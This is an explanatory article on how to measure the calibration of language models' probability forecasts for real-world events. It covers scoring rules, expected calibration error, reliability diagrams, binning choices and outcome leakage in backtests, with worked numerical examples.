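# Calibration of language-model probability forecasts for real-world events

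## What a calibrated forecast is

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster gives and how often the events then happen. If a forecaster gives 70% to many events and about 70% of them happen, the forecasts are calibrated at that level. In *Calibration of Probabilities*, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) trace the idea to 1906, when W. Ernest Cooke, the Government Astronomer for Western Australia, proposed that each weather prediction should come with a number showing how probable the forecaster thought it was. Psychologists later used calibration to study human judgement, and machine-learning researchers used it to check programs that sort things into classes. More recently, researchers have applied it to language models, which will give a probability for almost any future event when asked.

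A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1, given in advance, for a stated event that later resolves yes or no.

### One forecast and a hundred forecasts

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, asked language models 287 such questions, all as of 1 July 2026. One was whether the Bank of Korea would hold its base rate at 2.50% on 16 July. Models without search tools put the probability of a hold between 0.60 and 0.83, but the bank raised the rate.

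If a model in that range gave a hold a 70% chance, the rate rise doesn't show that its forecast was wrong, because the forecast left a 30% chance of another result. When the same models could search the news from before 1 July, they found the committee's split vote and the governor's guidance, and all of them cut the chance of a hold to 30% or less, so a better forecast was available. But a forecaster who knows little can still be calibrated if the events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, which can't be judged from a single rate decision.

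A long run of forecasts can show that a forecaster is poorly calibrated. In an extreme example from Lichtenstein and colleagues, someone assigns a probability of 0.7 to each of 10,000 independent statements and only 25 turn out true, which shows that something is wrong with the assessments. Far fewer than 10,000 statements are usually enough. If n independent events each have a 70% chance, the number that happen averages 0.7n, with a standard deviation of √(n × 0.7 × 0.3).

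- With 10 forecasts the average is 7, and a calibrated forecaster would still see 5 or fewer of the events happen about 15% of the time. Five out of ten is weak evidence of anything.
- With 100 forecasts the average is 70 and the standard deviation about 4.6, so the count should fall between 61 and 79 roughly 95% of the time. A count of 50 would turn up less than once in ten thousand such sets.

Forecasts about a single election night are not independent and can all miss together, so a hundred of them provide much less evidence about calibration than a hundred forecasts about unrelated events.

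The formal definition extends the 70% case to every number the forecaster uses:

P(event happens | forecast = p) = p, for every value of p.

*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) states the same condition in words: for every forecast value p, the event happens in 100 × p percent of the cases given that forecast.

### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

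A forecaster can be calibrated and still be almost useless. Suppose two forecasters answer the same 100 questions, of which 40 resolve yes, so the base rate is 40%. One, the constant forecaster, gives 40% every time. The other, the exaggerating forecaster, gives 95% to the half it considers likely and 5% to the rest.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Questions | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
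|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 40% | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Exaggerating | 95% | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| Exaggerating | 5% | 50 | 5 | 10% |

Discrimination is how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. The constant forecaster is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because it gives every question the same probability. The exaggerating forecaster discriminates well but is badly calibrated, since the events it forecast at 95% happened 70% of the time and those it forecast at 5% happened 10% of the time.

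Accuracy, in the narrow sense, is the share of questions on which the forecaster put more than half of the probability on the outcome that occurred. The constant forecaster always favours no and is right on 60 questions. The exaggerating forecaster is right on 80 (35 of the likely events and 45 of the unlikely ones). If its 95% forecasts were changed to 70% and its 5% forecasts to 10%, they would become calibrated, but it would still be right on 80 questions because no forecast would cross 50%. Accuracy therefore can't be used to detect exaggeration. Discrimination wouldn't change either. As Dimitriadis and colleagues explain, the standard curve for judging it depends only on the order of the forecasts, so rescaling them without changing their order doesn't affect the curve.

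A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to discriminate between events that will happen and events that won't. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of someone who assigns each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming Pope. One of them does, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they contain no information about which one it will be. In *Physics-based vs. data-driven 24-hour probabilistic forecasts of precipitation for northern tropical Africa* (2024), a rain forecast built from past climate records showed excellent calibration and no ability to discriminate. Ranking forecasters by calibration alone can therefore place one who tries to pick out the likely events below one who never tries.

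*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) gives a recent example of good ranking with poor probabilities, although its questions concern scientific hypotheses rather than world events. It measured ranking by how often a model gave a higher probability to a hypothesis that the evidence supported than to one that it did not, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.737 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.752. On the hundred questions in the table, the exaggerating forecaster would score 0.81 on this measure and the constant forecaster 0.5. On the Brier score, which measures the overall error of the probabilities, neither model did significantly better than a forecaster who always gave the base rate.

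Some papers, including one by Wang and colleagues, use "accuracy" more loosely, for any overall score of forecast quality. Models with similar scores of this kind can also differ in calibration. In that paper, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 with search scored within one point of each other on a scale where 100 is perfect, but the average gap between forecast and observed frequency was about 6 percentage points for Astra and 11 for Opus.

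### The reliability diagram, overconfidence and hedging

Researchers usually show calibration with a reliability diagram, also called a calibration curve. They group forecasts on resolved questions into ranges called bins, such as 60–69%, and plot each bin's average forecast on the horizontal axis against the share of its events that happened on the vertical axis. Calibrated forecasts fall on the diagonal. If a point is below the diagonal, the events happened less often than forecast, and if it is above, they happened more often.

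*Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces an early set of such data, 123 rain forecasts that Hallenbeck published in 1920. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53%, which puts the point a little above the diagonal. It rained after 7 of the 31 forecasts between 20% and 29%, or 23%, which is about right. If one of the 8 rainy days in the 15-forecast bin had been dry, its point would have dropped by almost 7 percentage points, so many diagrams also show how many forecasts each bin holds.

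An overconfident forecaster gives probabilities that are closer to 0 or 1 than the observed frequencies. High forecasts then fall below the diagonal and low forecasts above it, so the line through the points is flatter than the diagonal. Hedging, which most of the literature calls underconfidence, is the opposite error of giving probabilities too close to the middle. For example, a forecaster who gives 60% to events that happen 85% of the time, and 40% to events that happen 15% of the time, is hedging, and the line is steeper than the diagonal.

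Language models have often been overconfident. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), Qwen-32B assigned near-certain probabilities to events that happened about half the time. GPT-4.1 was close to calibrated for forecasts up to about 70%, but above that, events happened much less often than it predicted. Both models are now old, but it is still typical for models to be fairly well calibrated on unlikely events and too certain about likely ones.

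If all the points on one of these charts lie on the same side of the diagonal, the forecaster leans towards yes or towards no at every forecast level. This is a different fault from overconfidence or hedging, though papers don't always use separate terms for them. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, for instance, calls models above the diagonal "underconfident", but on a chart of event probabilities, points above the diagonal indicate hedging only where the forecasts exceed one half. Errors can also cancel inside a bin, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns. If a model gives 70% to sports events that happen 90% of the time and to an equal number of political events that happen 50% of the time, the combined point lies on the diagonal.

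A user who weighs the harm of acting needlessly against the harm of missing an event needs calibrated probabilities, because the right choice depends on how likely the event actually is. If a needless action is four times as bad as a missed event, the rule that Silva Filho and colleagues give implies that the user should act only when the probability is above 80%. A model that gives 90% to events that happen 60% of the time would lead this user to act when they shouldn't, however well it ranks the events.

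### Two quantities that papers call confidence

Papers on language models use "confidence" to mean either the probability that the event happens or the probability that the model's chosen answer is right. If a model gives yes a 20% probability, its confidence is 20% in the first sense and 80% in the second, because its chosen answer is no. Lichtenstein and colleagues already distinguished the "full-range" method, where any number from 0 to 1 is possible, from the "half-range" method, where a person picks the more likely of two answers and then gives a number of at least 0.5.

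For a single forecast, the probability of the event and the confidence in the chosen answer are easy to convert into each other, but their calibration charts can disagree. Suppose a model gives 20% to 50 events, of which 15 happen (30%), and 80% to another 50 events, of which 45 happen (90%). The chart of event probabilities has points at 20% and 80%, both ten percentage points above the diagonal, because the model underestimates the probability in both groups. The chart of confidence in the chosen answer has only one point, because all 100 answers have a confidence of 80%. The model's "no" was right 35 times and its "yes" 45 times, so 80 of the 100 answers were right and the point lies exactly on the diagonal. The model looks perfectly calibrated on this chart because its overconfidence in "no" and its underconfidence in "yes" cancel out.

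For yes/no questions, a chart of confidence in the chosen answer is easy to recognise because its left half is empty, as *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) notes. For event forecasts, a chart of event probabilities is safer because it shows errors on likely and unlikely events separately.

Confusing the two quantities can seriously distort a result. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade contracts on future events. Nel prompted each model to answer yes or no and then give its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer is "yes". The prompt then added that a model with 70% confidence should be correct about 70% of the time, which describes confidence in the chosen answer. If a model answers "no" and writes 95, the number could be its probability of "yes" or its confidence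 in "no".

The results suggest that this happened often. For DeepSeek-V3.2, one table puts the share of wrong answers above 90% confidence at 14.7%, while another gives an accuracy of only 30.8% in the top confidence bin. These figures can hardly measure the same thing. The most likely explanation, which Nel does not offer, is that the model wrote high numbers beside correct "no" answers and the reliability diagram counted them as high probabilities of yes. GPT-5.2 also fits this pattern, since it gave only one number below 50 in 300 questions, although 60% of the events did not happen. If this explanation is right, the paper's very large calibration errors come partly from the wording of the prompt and are weaker evidence about the models than they seem.

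### The models and the people they are compared with

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Pretraining adjusts the model until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Preference tuning then trains the base model to give answers that score higher with human raters or with a second model that imitates them. This can change how well calibrated the probabilities are, so results from one version of a model may not hold for another.

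A model's training data contains little or nothing from after its training cutoff. A question that resolved before that date may test the model's memory instead of its ability to forecast. The stated cutoffs are April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra and June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5, so Wang and colleagues set their forecast date at 1 July.

Researchers compare models with crowd aggregates, prediction markets and superforecasters. A crowd aggregate is the average or median of many people's forecasts on the same question. On a prediction market, such as Kalshi or Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a contract pays one dollar, a price of 62 cents implies a probability of roughly 62%. Wang and colleagues used the Polymarket price from about a minute before their forecast date, so that the market and the models had the same cutoff. Superforecasters are people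 researchers selected for staying among the most accurate entrants in forecasting tournaments. A model that matches one of these benchmarks does not necessarily match the others, because crowd aggregates and market prices pool many people's knowledge, while a superforecaster working alone has only their own research and judgement.

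## How calibration is measured from resolved questions

Once a set of questions has resolved, every forecast p has an outcome y beside it, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. All the common measures of calibration start from those two columns. Suppose a model answers 200 questions and uses only three probabilities:

| Forecast | Questions | Events that happened | Observed frequency | Gap |
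|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 12 | 15% | 5 points too low |
| 40% | 60 | 21 | 35% | 5 points too high |
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 15 points too high |

Of the 200 events, 78 happen, so the base rate is 39%. The forecasts average 43%, which is 4 percentage points too high. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, calls this difference "calibration in the large". A difference of zero doesn't show that a forecaster is well calibrated, because errors at high and low probabilities can cancel.

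### The Brier score, the log score and proper scoring

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

In the 90% group, each of the 45 events that happened has a squared error of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each of the 15 that didn't has a squared error of 0.81. The squared errors for all 200 questions sum to 36.8, so the Brier score is 36.8/200 = 0.184. Lower scores are better. A constant forecast of 50% would score 0.25, and a constant forecast of 39% would score 0.238.

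The log score is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened:

Log score = −(1/N) × Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

The model's log score is 0.566, against 0.693 for a constant 50% forecast. Some papers drop the minus sign, so higher is better. The Brier and log scores differ most on confident mistakes. If a model gives 1% to an event that happens, its Brier score for that forecast is 0.98 and its log score is 4.6. At 0.1%, the scores are 0.998 and 6.9. A forecast of exactly 0 for an event that happens makes the log score infinite, so researchers usually raise such forecasts to a floor such as 0.1% before scoring. The choice of floor can substantially affect the result.

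Both scores are strictly proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the probability it actually believes. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If the event has probability q and the forecast is p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest when p = q. The average absolute error |p − y| looks just as sensible but fails this test. Its expected value is q + p(1 − 2q), a straight line in p, so a forecaster who believes 70% would do best by answering 100%.

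Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, proposed the Brier Index because few people can read a squared probability:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier)

The model's index is 57.1, on a scale where always forecasting 50% gets 50 and perfect foresight gets 100. The index is not the percentage of correct answers. Someone who gives 51% to every event that happens and 49% to every event that doesn't is on the right side every time but gets 51. The three initially described the index as strictly proper, but withdrew the claim in March 2026 after readers pointed out that for a single question it is only the absolute error on another scale. This matters little in practice. They calculated that for ten independent questions the best-scoring forecast is very close to the honest one, and taking the square root of an average doesn't change how models rank.

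### Murphy's decomposition

A Brier score of 0.184 depends on the model's calibration, its ability to distinguish events that happen from those that don't, and the difficulty of the questions. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into these three parts. Let group k contain all the questions with forecast Pₖ. Let wₖ be the group's share of all questions, fₖ the fraction of its events that happened, and ō the base rate across all questions.

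1. Within a group, a share fₖ of the questions costs (1 − Pₖ)² each and the rest cost Pₖ² each. The average is fₖ(1 − Pₖ)² + (1 − fₖ)Pₖ² = (Pₖ − fₖ)² + fₖ(1 − fₖ).
2. Averaging over the groups gives Brier = Σ wₖ(Pₖ − fₖ)² + Σ wₖfₖ(1 − fₖ).
3. Because the frequencies average to the base rate, the second sum equals ō(1 − ō) − Σ wₖ(fₖ − ō)².

The result is

Brier = Σ wₖ(Pₖ − fₖ)² − Σ wₖ(fₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

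or, in words, reliability − discrimination + uncertainty. Reliability is an error in spite of its name, so lower is better. Murphy and most later writers call the middle term resolution. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes and is the same for every forecaster who answers the same questions.

| Forecast | Share | Reliability | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.00100 | 0.4 × 0.24² = 0.02304 |
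| 40% | 0.3 | 0.3 × 0.05² = 0.00075 | 0.3 × 0.04² = 0.00048 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 0.3 × 0.15² = 0.00675 | 0.3 × 0.36² = 0.03888 |
| Total | 1 | 0.0085 | 0.0624 |

Uncertainty is 0.39 × 0.61 = 0.2379, and 0.0085 − 0.0624 + 0.2379 = 0.184, as before.

Recalibration can repair only the reliability term. Replacing the model's forecasts of 10%, 40% and 90% with the observed frequencies of 15%, 35% and 75% reduces reliability to zero and the Brier score to 0.1755. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, shows that, in general, reliability is the score of the original forecasts minus the score of the recalibrated ones, and discrimination is the score of a constant base-rate forecast minus the score of the recalibrated ones. To get below 0.1755, the model would need better information or better reasoning to work out, for example, which of its 60 questions at 90% were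 likely to be among the 15 failures.

Even the 0.0085 overstates what recalibration could achieve, because the corrected values come from the same outcomes used to score them. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that decompositions computed from a sample generally have this bias. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who used these three probabilities equally often would still have an average reliability term of 0.0021, because the observed frequencies would differ from the forecasts by chance. A common adjustment subtracts an estimate of this noise, fₖ(1 − fₖ)/(nₖ − 1) for a group of nₖ questions, and reduces the 0.0085 to 0.0057. The bias grows as the groups get smaller. If every forecast were a different number, every observed frequency would be 0 or 1, the "recalibrated" forecasts would be perfect, and recalibration would seem able to remove the whole Brier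 score.

### Expected calibration error and what chance produces

The expected calibration error, or ECE, uses the same gaps as the reliability term but doesn't square them:

ECE = Σ w_b × |mean forecast in bin b − observed frequency in bin b|

The model's ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.08, an average gap of 8 percentage points. ECE is easy to read, which is probably why it is popular. But it is not a proper scoring rule, since anyone who knew the base rate could get a perfect ECE by forecasting that rate for every question.

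Even a calibrated forecaster will almost never have an ECE of zero, because ECE averages absolute errors, so chance errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. The expected ECE from chance alone is easy to calculate for 287 questions, the number Wang and colleagues used, if the forecasts are spread evenly over ten bins.

- Each bin holds about 28.7 questions. If its events each have probability p, the observed frequency has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/28.7), which is 0.041 in the lowest bin (p = 0.05) and 0.093 in a middle bin (p = 0.45).
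- Averaged over the ten bins, the standard deviation is 0.074.
- The mean absolute size of a normally distributed error is about 0.8 times its standard deviation, and 0.8 × 0.074 ≈ 0.06.

A perfectly calibrated forecaster shows an ECE of about 0.06 on 287 questions. With ten evenly filled bins, such a forecaster's ECE is close to 1/√N, where N is the number of questions. This gives 0.03 for 1,000 questions and 0.01 for 10,000.

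In the results from Wang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra's ECE of 0.058 is what chance error would give a perfectly calibrated model, so it isn't evidence of miscalibration, though it doesn't prove calibration either. That chance value has a standard deviation of about 0.015, and Claude Opus 5.5's ECE of 0.110 is more than three standard deviations above it. Opus is therefore very likely miscalibrated, unless the questions are so closely related that chance errors are much larger than this calculation assumes.

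In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, sorting 200 predictions into 15 bins each time. The ECE was consistently well above zero, and this upward bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. Comparing models by ECE therefore tends to understate the lead of a well-calibrated model.

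Chance can also mislead readers about where the errors are. In the 200-question example, the 5-point gaps at 10% and 40% are 1.5 and 0.8 standard deviations from zero, so they could easily be luck. The 15-point gap at 90% is nearly four standard deviations from zero, which is clear evidence that the model is overconfident at that level.

### The choice of bins, and measures without bins

Suppose an analyst sorts the same 200 forecasts into two bins, below and above 50%. The lower bin holds 140 questions. Their mean forecast of 22.9% is close to the observed frequency of 23.6% because the errors at 10% and 40% nearly cancel. The change in bins alone lowers the ECE from 0.08 to 0.05, and a single bin would lower it to 0.04.

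Wide bins hide calibration errors, but narrowing them adds noise. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) calls these problems binning bias and statistical bias. With 287 questions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.04 with five bins and 0.08 with twenty. In simulations, Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the sample, and that bins holding equal numbers of forecasts give a more accurate ECE than bins of equal width. They proposed adding bins for as long as the observed frequency rises from each bin to the next. ECE identified the best of three recalibration methods for 7 of 10 image classifiers with this rule, but for only 3 with the usual 15 equal-width bins.

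Binning also introduces an error into Murphy's decomposition, which assumes that all forecasts in a group are equal. With two bins, the three terms in the example add up to 0.189, but the Brier score is 0.184. In *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe trace the mismatch to how much the forecasts vary within each bin and how closely that variation tracks the outcomes. In their sea-temperature forecasts, the three terms added up to as much as 25% more than the true Brier score when there were few bins. Siegert's method calculates each term by subtracting one whole score from another, so the terms always add up to the exact Brier score.

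Some measures avoid bins. A smoothed calibration error estimates the observed frequency at each forecast value from the outcomes of nearby forecasts, giving closer ones more weight. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* used a measure of this kind. Smoothing removes the jumps at bin edges, but an analyst may still have to decide what counts as nearby. *V-ECE* (2026) instead fits a correction on some of the questions, applies it to the others, and counts the improvement in score as calibration error. Noise in the fitted correction can only lower this estimate, whereas noise raises ordinary ECE.

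*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) explains that no estimator of squared ECE is reliable in finite samples without some assumption about the forecasts and outcomes. One such assumption is that events forecast at 71% and 72% happen about equally often.

### Calibration slope and intercept

A logistic regression makes a stronger assumption and gets by with fewer questions. It works with log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. The analyst fits

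log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the forecast

to all the questions at once. A calibrated forecaster has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. A slope below 1 means overconfidence, because the true log-odds are closer to zero than the forecast ones, and a slope above 1 means hedging. The intercept shows what happens at 50%. If it is negative, events forecast at 50% happen less than half the time.

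For the 200 questions the slope is 0.65, with a standard error of 0.10, and the intercept is −0.33, with a standard error of 0.17. According to the fitted line, a forecast of 90% corresponds to a true probability of about 75%, 50% to 42%, and 10% to 15%. The slope is clearly below 1, and the lean towards yes is less certain. ECE gives only the size of the errors, but slope and intercept also give their direction. (Some analysts hold the slope at 1 when they fit the intercept, which measures the overall lean. Here that gives −0.30.)

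The regression can only detect calibration errors that fit a straight line in log-odds. If a model is well calibrated up to 70% and overconfident above it, the regression may give a moderate slope that describes neither range well, so the reliability diagram is still necessary. Forecasts of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log-odds, so forecasts must be limited to a minimum above 0 and a maximum below 1 here too.

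*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* applies the same idea to forecast updates. It compares how far a model's log-odds move after a new piece of evidence with how far the outcomes justify moving them. A slope below 1 in this comparison means the model overreacts.

### Intervals when questions are related

Most papers get their margins of error from a bootstrap. The analyst randomly draws questions from the original set, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the set, and then recomputes the measure. After thousands of such draws, the middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval. To compare two models, the analyst uses the same draws for both and records the difference each time. This paired version is more precise because hard questions affect both models. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) used it on Polymarket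 questions and found no significant improvement from one Claude version to the next.

Resampling questions one at a time treats them as independent, which they often aren't. Some of the 287 questions from Wang and colleagues are about 20 market instruments, each measured against its closing price on 30 June. A general rise in prices during July could make many of these questions resolve yes together. Wang and colleagues resampled single questions, so their intervals are probably somewhat too narrow.

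The remedy is to resample related questions together, so that each resample includes or omits all the questions about one market move or one election as a group. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* did this with its test episodes. Ignoring the grouping can greatly understate the uncertainty. Suppose 200 questions come in 40 groups of five, and forecast errors within a group have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the average is then 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times what it would be if the errors were independent, so the 200 questions carry about as much information as 91 independent ones.

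The ordinary bootstrap also gives misleading intervals for ECE. Resampling adds noise to the sampling noise already in the data, which shifts the interval upward, so it almost never includes zero, even for a calibrated model. A better check is to assume that every forecast probability is exactly right, simulate outcomes from the forecasts many times, and count how often the simulated ECE is at least as large as the real one. The simulation should also give related questions correlated outcomes.

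### Why scores from different question sets don't compare

Wang and colleagues also built a set of 300 Polymarket questions, of which only 22% resolved yes. A constant base-rate forecast has a Brier Index of 58.4 on that set, but only about 51.5 on the 287 questions, where 62% resolved yes. GPT-6 Astra, after searching the news, scored 58.4 on the 287 questions. That took forecasting ability, although a constant forecast gets the same score on the Polymarket set without any.

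Analysts can correct for the base rate by reporting the improvement over the constant forecast, 1 − Brier/uncertainty. The model in the 200-question example improves on it by 23%. In the test by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 had almost the same Brier score, 0.183, but the constant forecast scored 0.216 on those questions, so the improvement was only 15%. This comparison slightly understates the forecaster's skill, since nobody knows the exact base rate of a question set in advance.

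Two sets of questions can have the same base rate but differ in difficulty. Hoessly simulated two sets in which half the events happen. In one, the true probabilities were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and forecasts that missed them by up to 20 percentage points had a typical Brier score of 0.179. In the other, the true probabilities lay closer to 50%, and forecasts that matched them exactly scored 0.200. Lower Brier scores are better, so the less accurate forecasts scored better because their questions were easier. Comparisons are safest when every model answers the same questions, though some leaderboards adjust scores for difficulty instead.

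For the same reason, a good Brier score is not evidence of calibration. In the 200-question example, the model scores 0.184, much better than the calibrated constant forecast's 0.238, even though events it gives a 90% chance happen 75% of the time. The reliability term makes up less than 5% of its score. Squaring keeps the penalty for moderate miscalibration small. Hoessly notes that missing the true probability by 10 points adds only 0.01 to the expected Brier score, whereas moving from events with a 10% chance to events with a 20% chance adds 0.07 even for a perfect forecaster. Of the model versions trained in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, the one with the best Brier score, 0.177, had a calibration error of 0.066, about twice the 0.032 of the best-calibrated versions.

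### How many forecasts it takes to tell 2% from 5%

Average scores are least useful for detecting miscalibration on rare events. If a model assigns a 2% probability to events that happen 5% of the time, it understates the risk by more than half, but its expected Brier score rises by only 0.03² = 0.0009. Finding the error requires counting how often the events happen and comparing that with the forecast.

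Out of 50 events forecast at 2%, an average of one would occur if the model were calibrated, and 2.5 would occur if the true rate were 5%. Counts from 0 to 3 are plausible in both cases. With 200 forecasts, the averages are 4 and 10. An analyst who treats 8 or more events as evidence of miscalibration would wrongly flag a calibrated model 5% of the time and would detect the 5% rate 79% of the time. A reasonable test therefore needs at least about 200 independent forecasts at 2%, and distinguishing 2% from 3% takes about 1,400. A benchmark with a few hundred questions in total will almost never have that many at one low probability, so its results can't support claims about how a model handles rare events.

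### What a calibration report should contain

At a minimum, a report on a model's calibration should give:

- the number of questions, the base rate, and how many questions the model left unanswered (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol declined some political questions in the tests by Wang and colleagues);
- the Brier score or log score, next to the score of a constant base-rate forecast on the same questions;
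- a reliability diagram or table with the number of forecasts in each bin;
- the ECE, the rule for forming the bins, and the ECE that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show on the same forecasts;
- the calibration slope and intercept;
- intervals for these figures, with a statement of which questions the analyst treated as related.

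## Choosing questions whose answers the model cannot know

A calibration test means little if the model already had access to the outcomes. Researchers can prevent this in two ways. In a live test, they ask about unresolved events and wait for the outcomes. In a backtest, they ask about resolved events and give the model only material from before a chosen forecast date.

### Live tests and backtests

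A live test can't leak the outcome, because nobody knows it yet. But developers have to wait for the results, often for weeks or months, and wait again if they change the system. The questions also depend on which ones are open at the time, so the scores of a model tested in spring and another tested in autumn aren't comparable.

A backtest gives results immediately, and every model can answer the same questions. *FutureSim* (2026) uses 330 questions that resolved between January and March 2026, after the training cutoffs of the models it tests, and lets the models read only articles published up to the simulated day. But the questions must resolve after the latest cutoff of any model tested and before the day of the test. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, this window is shrinking because developers now release models sooner after their cutoffs and replace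 them faster. This pushes backtests towards short-range questions, and good calibration over three weeks is weak evidence of good calibration a year ahead.

The main drawback of a backtest is the risk of leakage, which can hide overconfidence as well as raise scores. Suppose a model gives 95% to 60 events whose outcomes it doesn't know, and 42 of them (70%) happen. It also gives 95% to 40 other events because of leaked pages, and all 40 happen. In total, 82 of the 100 events happen, so the model appears overconfident by 13 percentage points instead of 25.

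### Training data from after the stated cutoff

Developers publish a training cutoff to warn users that a model's knowledge may be out of date, so the date doesn't guarantee that the model has no later information. It may cover only pretraining, while preference-tuning data collected afterwards contains newer facts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When asked when Biden met Xi in 2023, the model could not identify a meeting. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November, it answered with the correct date, 15 November. This doesn't prove that the model had later information, because newspapers were already discussing the visit in October and the date may have been a guess.

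A model's release date is a safer limit than its stated cutoff, because most developers don't change the weights after release. Leaving a few months after the stated cutoff is less safe but keeps more questions. Wang and colleagues did neither for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September and had a stated cutoff in the month before their forecast date. They argue that none of their models appears to have learned the outcomes in training, because the best Brier Index without search was only 55.0. That score rules out a model having learned many of the answers, but not some of them. A model that had learned a tenth of the 287 answers and gave the base rate for the rest would score only about 54.

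### Updated pages and search rankings

Search engines can limit results by date, but they attach a single date to a page whose content may keep changing. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Yahoo Finance page of past share prices. The page has an old date, but its table runs up to the day of the search and can include the price being forecast. News sites also revise articles and place newer headlines beside them.

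Chai and colleagues used a language model to remove search results that revealed the answer or came from after the forecast date. With those results removed, the scores of five models on the same 61 questions fell by 25 to 37 points out of 100. Some of this drop may come from the filter, which had access to the answer and so can remove genuine early predictions that proved right while leaving wrong ones in place.

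Wang and colleagues avoided this by showing their filter neither the question nor the answer. It withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. They also tested every model with only a fixed archive of pages saved before the forecast date, which can't contain later news. Adding live search to the archive, or replacing the archive with it, improved the Brier Index by at most 1.5 points, so any leaks that got past the filter probably had little effect.

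Search results can leak information even when every page is old and unchanged, because today's search engines may rank old pages by what has become important since. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a search for "wuhan", limited to dates before December 2018, that prominently displayed the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the pandemic. Removing individual pages can't solve this, because the leak comes from the ranking. A safer method is to rank pages using only word statistics from before the forecast date, as Wang and colleagues do in their archive.

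### Questions written from articles that report the outcome

Many backtests have a language model read a news article and write a question that the article answers. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenForesight, a dataset built this way from about 248,000 articles. Over 40% of the questions the pipeline had selected contained the answer string, even though the prompts told the model to avoid this. A second model rewrote or rejected about 90% of these questions, and a text search for the exact answer removed the rest, though such a search can miss a paraphrase.

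Late reporting is another problem. If an article in June describes something that happened in April, the answer to a question dated June may have been public for weeks. For their test questions, Chandak and colleagues used a model with web search to find the earliest date on which each question could have resolved, and kept only the 64% that resolved after May 2025. They also gave the forecasting models only articles published at least a month before resolution.

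An oddly specific question can reveal its answer even when its wording contains no other clue. One question in Daily Oracle, a dataset that Dai and colleagues generated from news, asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Hardly anyone would ask this unless it had happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* reports a test in which a small text classifier from 2021 learned to answer such questions without reading any news. It was right over 80% of the time on a set with equal numbers of yes and no answers, but only 55% of the time on questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus and 59% on those from Manifold, another forecasting platform.

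Knowing that a question has resolved can also reveal its answer. If a backtest in 2025 includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another had this flaw. The remedy is to include only questions that would have resolved by the test date whatever the answer.

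The Polymarket questions that Wang and colleagues used don't all meet this condition. All had resolved by 16 September 2026, but one example in the paper is whether GPT-6 will be released by 30 September. That question resolved yes because GPT-6 came out before the 16 September cutoff. If it hadn't, the question would still have been open on that date and would have been left out. In a set that includes such questions, events happen more often than even a perfect forecaster would expect.

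### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

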